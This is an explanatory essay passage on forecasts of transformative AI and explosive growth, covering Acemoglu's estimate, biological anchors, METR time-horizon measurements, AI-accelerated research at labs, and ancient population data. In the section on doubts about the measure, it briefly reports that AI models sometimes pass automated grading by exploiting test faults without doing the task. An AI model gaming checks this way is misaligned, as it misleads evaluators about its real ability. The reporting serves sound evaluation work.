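The survey is weaker evidence about extreme outcomes. Respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles rather than the probability of 30% growth, and the researchers cut off the combined distributions at 10% growth. Respondents were also younger and less published than the full group of economists invited, though the results changed little when Karger and colleagues adjusted them for experience and location.

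### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American output by a total of roughly 1% over ten years, which is one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect.

He treats the economy as a collection of tasks. A version of a result called Hulten's theorem then says that the gain in overall productivity is the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimated each part from other researchers' work:

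- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by the wages that people earn for them.
- Using AI would be profitable in about 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks.
- Experiments with early AI tools found labour savings that averaged 27%. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Higher productivity also encourages investment, which brings the increase in output to between 0.93% and 1.16%. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that were easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduces his estimate to at most 0.90%.

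The main reply to Acemoglu is that he has estimated the effect of existing AI, not of the AI that may exist later. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. They think forecasts differ so much mainly because AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists do not. Acemoglu also leaves out the possibility that AI will transform science, which he considers unlikely within ten years.

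His method is poorly suited to more powerful systems in any case. Even if AI could do every task at no cost, the formula would predict only a doubling of productivity over the decade, or about 7% growth a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out the possibility that output is invested in more machines, which then produce more output. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence about whether transformative AI would cause explosive growth.

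Even for present-day AI, the result is sensitive to the inputs. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel started from the same study of which tasks AI can affect and estimated extra productivity growth of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly 8 to 20 times Acemoglu's figure. Growth in the leading countries would still be far below 30%.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts came from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

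### Would the same reasoning have failed before?

Davidson argues that 30% growth can't be ruled out just because it has never happened, since the same reasoning has failed repeatedly. In 5000 BCE, when growth had never exceeded 0.03% a year, it would have ruled out 0.3%. In 1750, when growth had never exceeded 0.3%, it would have ruled out 3%. Historical experience therefore cannot justify treating 30% growth as almost impossible.

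However, a more modest version of the rule, predicting only that growth would not rise tenfold within the next 80 years, would have been right every time. Davidson acknowledges that reaching 30% growth by 2100 would require a faster tenfold increase than any before it. He answers that the intervals between past increases have been shrinking.

Supporters of the steady-growth view can also argue that they know more than a forecaster in 1750 did. They have 150 years of evidence that large increases in output no longer produce faster growth, and Jones's model offers an explanation. This is a better reason to doubt an explosion than the absence of one so far. It would stop applying if AI could do the work of researchers, because the supply of research would then no longer depend on population growth.

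## The case for transformative AI that rests on AI itself

Some forecasters try to assess whether AI can do the work of researchers without using economic history. They look at the computing power available to train AI, the length of the tasks it can complete, and how much it already speeds up AI research. Many of their forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because this definition concerns capability, a forecast date for AGI is not necessarily a forecast date for economic growth of 20–30% a year.

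### Computing power and biological anchors

Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. In her draft report that year, Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system and when developers would have that much computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reviews her method and its errors.

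Nobody knew how much computation a human-level system would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The most natural one assumes a system that does about as much computation as a human brain. Training takes more computation if the system must plan further ahead, because learning is slower when it takes a long time to find out whether a plan worked. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for planning over seconds, weeks and years. Her largest anchor was all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution, and it treated the contribution of every animal except nematode worms as negligible. She combined the anchors in a weighted average.

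She then projected how much computation would be available by multiplying the money that companies would spend on training by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so she also multiplied by their improvement. Forecasters call the product effective compute. Transformative AI becomes possible when effective compute reaches the estimated requirement.

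A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the gap was about twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year, roughly the rate forecasters assumed, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6) years, or about 22, which gives a date of 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold each year, as it actually did, closing the gap takes about 12 years, which gives 2032.

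Cotra's original median forecast for transformative AI was near 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI helps with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions against data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 as the date for AGI.

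Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the roughly 1.3-fold they had expected. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7.

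Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the best program of 2019 could match one from 2012 with 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Later research found that the pace varies tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

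Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, thought the whole method was flawed. He doubted that the anchors were evidence of what a machine would need. He also expected someone to discover a new approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent, much as aeroplanes went from impossible to build in 1900 to possible in 1920. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner.

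Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change of approach had occurred by 2026, and that the disputed anchors hardly affect the forecast date. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the human brain with a planning period of hours to days gives nearly the same date. This stability doesn't show that the brain is the right comparison, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI.

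The revised date of 2030 is also less impressive than it looks, because it can only be compared with current opinion. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date, though there is no way to know. The retrospectives provide good evidence that effective compute has grown much faster than she assumed, but hardly any about how much of it AGI requires.

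The original forecast was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for using single values rather than ranges for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress.

### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities with a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, so the horizon measures difficulty. AI models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

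METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
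3. The AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

where *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which implies that *b* is about 0.86. If the same curve applied to very reliable work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because accurate ones would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

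The horizon averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks. On that set, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports doubling times of 196 days (about 6.4 months) over 2019–2025 and 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The 95% confidence intervals of the two estimates nearly overlap, but do not.

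By May 2026 the best models were reaching the limits of METR's test. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with new tests that include tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

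### Extending the trend to a month and a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. The table uses the two commonly quoted doubling times and repeats the calculation with a starting point of 40 hours, or one working week, in November.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months |
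|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | Working month | 3.4 | spring 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | Working year | 7.0 | mid-2030 | September 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Working month | 2.1 | early 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Working year | 5.6 | early 2030 | autumn 2028 |

The starting point barely affects the dates, but the choice of doubling time shifts the date for a time horizon of one working year by well over a year. An earlier extrapolation, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, projected a horizon of one working month at the end of 2027 on the faster trend, so progress since then has been slightly faster than it projected.

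The faster trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it partly to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. Companies could increase spending on this training quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it made up a large share. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. If the 3.6-month figure is right, no slowdown had appeared by November.

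Some forecasters expect the doublings to speed up. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", allows for this in its forecasting model. One reason is that a system able to do any task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measure, warns that the project's forecasts are highly sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and there is little data on that.

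A small change in this assumption has a large effect. If the next doubling takes four months from May 2026 and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1, or 40, months, in September 2029. If each doubling takes 20% less time, it becomes infinite after 20 months, in January 2028. The calculation does not use economic history, but it has the same weakness as Roodman's date of 2047, because the shape of the curve is what makes the quantity infinite on a particular date.

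### Doubts about the measure

The long end of the scale has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range that mattered for the best models at the time, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. It adds that AI companies train their models on similar problems in cybersecurity and machine learning. Models may therefore be improving faster on the test than on work that companies haven't targeted.

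The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the four-month rate it would shift the forecast by about five months. A more serious problem is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

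Scores also depend on how METR treats cheating. An AI model can sometimes pass the automatic marking without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test. METR searches for such cases with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding on the score. Those decisions can change the measured horizon a great deal because there are so few long tasks. Counting the suspicious runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, and neither number is obviously the model's true ability.

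Many employers would also want a success rate well above 50%. Requiring 80% divides the horizon by about five, a loss of 2.3 doublings. That delays each date in the table by about nine months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. The delay is modest because the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

The gap between test tasks and real jobs is probably larger. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, because an experienced employee who knows the project would be faster. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which would take more than three years even at the faster rate.

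METR's November update included tasks that are harder to grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness matters more for a forecast of transformative AI than an error in the length of a programming task.

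### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI improves AI research, progress could outpace past trends. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, gives figures on how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users.

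These are the company's own estimates, but they are informative about real work. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's test. Part of the difference could be that METR timed people who don't know the project. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that experts may be as much as ten times faster than those people.

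The difference is larger at higher reliability. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of real research task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates predict, so the gap is widening.

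OpenAI's figures for longer tasks give more support to early dates. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. AI's ability to attempt long tasks seems to be improving faster than its reliability on short ones. Even this comparison is uncertain. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures, points out that researchers may give agents different work as the agents improve.

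Success on tasks is only indirect evidence of faster research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a change in the overall pace. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

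METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this share very uncertain and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. If 80% is right, other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its earlier level.

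Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this argument, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the change.

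In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported a far larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not necessarily speed up the whole company. The measured pace supports that judgement.

OpenAI's index scores show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and versions differ, but OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, far from double. Naam argues that Anthropic may have been catching up as well as accelerating.

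Even if AI really doubled the pace of research, the speedup might stop there, because each further discovery is harder than the last. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company had no additional computing power or researchers. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed for progress to sustain itself. However, the data are also consistent with much weaker or stronger returns.

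In simulations that drew every input from a range of published estimates, AI progress became self-sustaining 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an event, since the ranges only reflect disagreement in past data. The result depended most on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The calculation also covers only AI labour replacing human labour, and omits the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

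The evidence therefore suggests that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, though by how much is uncertain. Whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups remains an open question. People are still central to the work. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models.

### Current forecasts and what they predict

Astral Codex Ten puts the usual range of current AGI forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The central dates below show how much a forecast depends on the event being predicted. The survey dates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues describe, and the *METR Time Horizons* date is a median of three years, counted from early 2026.

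| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI, defined by economic growth | about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same | 2040 |
| Davidson's model, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch's data, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | AGI | about 2029 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

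The survey's dates were 13 years earlier than those in the previous year's survey for machines that outperform people at every task, and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, have also moved earlier. Its questions define AGI by a list of tests, which sometimes includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that expected dates on such questions had gone from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

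"AI 2027", a more specific forecast from the AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which AI could complete software tasks of several months by late 2026, and of more than a year by the end of 2027. Naam says this scenario overestimates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. By contrast, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) Both could be right, since how fast AI improves on tests is different from how reliably it does ordinary work.

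The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute were more cautious, giving the "rapid" scenario for 2030 a 14% chance. That scenario is demanding because it includes physical work, whereas some of the AI forecasts in the table would count a system that can only do work on a computer.

Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. However, the people who answer surveys and bet on markets can read the models, and they have all watched the same AI systems improve. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their dates independently.

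### How far the case is independent

None of the three arguments relies on a date or growth rate from the history of GWP. If Roodman's ancient population figures were worthless, the measured time horizons and the growth of effective compute would not change. In that sense, the case is independent of both the long-acceleration view and the steady-growth view.

The case from AI itself borrows from growth economics. Tadepalli takes his equation for AI progress from Jones's model of how ideas get harder to find, and his range for how easily research tasks can substitute for one another from models of economic growth. These assumptions about how production works affect whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining, but the forecast does not use the long record of world output.

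The case from AI itself is also an extrapolation, and it draws on a much shorter record than the economic case does. METR's series begins in 2019, and its faster trend covers only a few years. Like any fitted curve, it may not hold under different conditions. The quantities measured are at least more directly related to transformative AI than the size of the economy in 1400 is.

The arguments also overlap, so one mistaken estimate could affect every part of the case. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, which leaves 54% for computing power. Cotra's model also depends on computing power and better algorithms. Efficiency gains are the most important unknown in whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, and the main error in biological anchors concerned algorithmic progress.

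Naam reports that each five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which almost exactly matches the recent trend in METR's data. This agreement eases concern about errors in either test. But both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark, so they do little to resolve the doubt about judgement.

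The arguments could fail together if computing power stopped growing. Effective compute would then grow only through better algorithms. If time horizons grew at 46% of their earlier rate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to nearly nine months, and AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year in mid-2031 instead of September 2028. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers also use computing power to test new algorithms.

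## Whether growth before 1900 accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps

The world economy grows faster now than it did in 5000 BCE. On the long-acceleration view, growth sped up along the way because the economy was getting larger. If so, a forecaster can extrapolate that relationship to a date, as Roodman did. But growth may instead have changed only a few times, for separate reasons such as the invention of farming and the use of coal. In that case, past growth rates could not be used to predict the date of the next change.

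Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) popularised the smooth account with a chart of how long the economy took to double at each date. The points form a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early 21st century. Roodman draws a similar chart of gross world product (GWP), on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle waves. Both of his axes are logarithmic, which makes large errors look small. GWP grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, so an error of a factor of two moves a point by only 6% of the vertical distance between the points for those two years.

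Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, compared the view that growth accelerated smoothly with the view that the industrial revolution was a one-off change. He found very little evidence for smooth acceleration, but thought the historical data were too poor to settle the question. Christiano and Roodman replied at length in the comments.

### Where the ancient figures come from

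Most of the series that economists use go back to one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Maddison relied heavily on it for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Brad De Long's world output series, which Hanson used, starts from Kremer's population figures. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long filled gaps in the income data using a relationship between income and population growth that held from roughly 1850 to 1950.

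Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones themselves joked that they did "not often" pull their numbers out of the sky.

Kremer reprints three world population series that rival his own, and the four differ widely, with estimates of 133, 170, 256 and 300 million for about the year 1. For 4000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people and Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. In Deevey's series, population grew by 0.07% a year from 8000 to 4000 BCE, then only 0.01% a year for the next four thousand years. That looks more like a jump when farming began than a smooth acceleration.

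Kremer argues that random errors would hide acceleration rather than create it. If an estimate is too low, growth in the following period looks too fast, so small populations wrongly appear to grow quickly. He adds that McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population rising after major inventions and then levelling off, which would bias their figures towards jumps. Both points are reasonable, but the first applies only to random errors. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, and errors in those inferences could create a false pattern in either direction.

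### Whether growth sped up before 1700

The table shows average growth rates calculated from the population figures that Kremer used.

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% |
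| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.59% |

Growth rose over the period as a whole, but in the first millennium CE it was only a third as fast as in the millennium before, when there were far fewer people.

Garfinkel fitted an equation of the same form as Roodman's to these population data:

growth rate = *a* × *P*^*b*

where *P* is population, *a* is a constant and *b* corresponds to Roodman's *B*, so a value of 0 means exponential growth. Using data up to 1700, he found a confidence interval for *b* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject plain exponential growth. He couldn't reject considerable acceleration either. At 0.5, the growth rate would double every time the population quadrupled.

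The result depends on how much weight each observation gets. A brief disaster affects average growth over 50 years much more than average growth over 5,000, so Kremer gave long intervals more weight. He then found a significant link between population and growth in every sample that ran past 4000 BCE. Garfinkel also found acceleration with the same weighting, but it came mostly from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, *b* was not significantly above 0 until about the industrial revolution. So the disagreement is largely about whether the slow growth at the start of farming belongs to the same process as later growth.

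Adding modern data doesn't settle whether earlier growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Garfinkel points out that an invented series with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also give a positive *b*. Kremer's tests show a break in 1800 if the data end in 1960, but not if they end in 1990.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong hypothesis. In much of his document, Garfinkel argues against Kremer's estimate of an exponent of about 1, which would make the growth rate proportional to population. But any exponent above 0 implies an eventual explosion, and Roodman's own estimate for GWP is only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that the important question is whether the exponent is above 0, and that his document had confusingly mixed that test with the test of whether it is 1.

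Roodman also wanted critics to state a full statistical model, including how its errors behave. Without one, they could claim that any curve fits by attributing every discrepancy to error. The errors of a good model should be unrelated to one another, and Kremer had checked for this. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and said he would want accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700 to yield an exponent not significantly below 0.5. Roodman's own model does not fully meet the standard of unrelated errors, since its errors cluster in the nineteenth century and in recent decades. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes.

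Christiano made a simpler argument from long averages. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous ten thousand years. In Kremer's figures, population grew only about 42-fold in that time, and most people remained close to subsistence, so output cannot have grown anywhere near 13,000-fold. Growth must therefore have sped up well before the industrial revolution.

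Garfinkel answered that one unusually fast millennium could be due to chance, and that the data were too unreliable for the comparison to be strong evidence. Christiano acknowledged that the argument depends heavily on the population in the year 0. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

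Whether growth appears to accelerate can depend on a single population estimate. With McEvedy and Jones's figure of 170 million people in the year 1, annual population growth rises from 0.037% over the previous ten thousand years to 0.073% between then and 1600. Replacing that figure with John Durand's 300 million changes the rates to 0.043% and 0.037%, so growth no longer accelerates.

Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but he still preferred the smooth account. It has fewer adjustable parameters than a series of separate exponentials, and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce acceleration after 1500.

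### Evidence from radiocarbon dating

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones by counting radiocarbon-dated remains such as charcoal and bones, because more people generally leave more remains. In the studies Garfinkel examined, many regions had a sharp surge in population, often followed by a long period with little growth or a decline. The researchers often attributed the surges to the beginning of intensive agriculture. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes a similar pattern in more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates from 12 parts of Europe, where early farming populations rose and fell sharply.

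Roodman found this the most interesting part of Garfinkel's document. Christiano was more doubtful, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He added that a smooth process with random shocks would also produce surges, and that researchers may have dated "intensive agriculture" by looking for when population began to rise. Garfinkel agreed that this dating problem was a real possibility, and gave about a one-third chance that radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two accounts.

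Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming populations in Europe grew no faster than foraging populations in North America at the same time. They put long-term growth worldwide at 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years. If they are right, growth neither accelerated smoothly during that time nor jumped when people began to farm, and the main acceleration came much later. That would be a problem for both Hanson's farming mode and Roodman's curve. It would also leave unexplained why farming so often replaced foraging without making populations grow faster.

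### Whether the causes of growth changed

Garfinkel leans towards jumps mainly because foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to have grown in different ways. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. Farmers cleared land, improved crops and acquired draught animals, but they got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, feed or fuel. Industrial societies could use fossil fuels and organise research.

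He also thinks population size poorly explains where the industrial revolution began. China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so institutions can slow growth whatever a country's size. Kremer's model allows for some of this, because inventions spread between countries and a small country can use ideas from everywhere.

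Christiano replied that a long list of differences is an argument for smooth change, unless something made them all change at once. Garfinkel offered the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Christiano answered that the trade boom was itself an acceleration of the kind a forecaster wants to predict. He added that a lag of a few centuries between Britain and China would be ordinary noise in a model that covers ten thousand years.

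A different problem is that population can grow quickly without much new technology, as it seems to have done in China. China's population rose from 160 to 330 million between 1700 and 1800, nearly 60% of the world's increase in Kremer's data. Garfinkel attributes this growth largely to trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. He cites estimates that income per person in China fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Much of the apparent acceleration just before the industrial revolution may therefore reflect a one-off exchange of crops between continents, rather than more people having more ideas.

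### Five regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's best evidence that population affects technology comes from five regions that were largely cut off from one another around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the sea. This evidence does not depend on the ancient population totals. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them around 1500. Kremer assumed that the regions began with similar technology and that their initial populations were proportional to land area. He then chose one parameter to match the Old World's population density and used it to predict the other regions' densities.

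| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 | – |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and farming, mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the chance of five regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 120. But his prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of more than six. He attributes this partly to poor data and partly to possible faults in the model.

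The figure of 1 in 120 assumes that land area could matter only through population. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argues that Eurasia's advantage came largely from having more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The Americas had fewer, and Australia had hardly any. This explanation gives the same order for the three largest regions.

It doesn't explain the difference between Tasmania and mainland Australia, since neither had farming. Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. As Kremer notes, Diamond himself blamed Tasmania's small population in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Discover, 1993). Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* reports that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model in 2004 to reach a similar conclusion, that the island's population, about 4,000 in the 18th century, had at some point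 become too small to pass on complex skills.

The isolated regions are good evidence that a very small population holds technology back, but weaker evidence that growth keeps rising with population among hundreds of millions of people. They also don't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. If larger populations discovered farming sooner, and growth jumped when they did, the regions would probably have ended up in the same order.

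### What each account implies for forecasts

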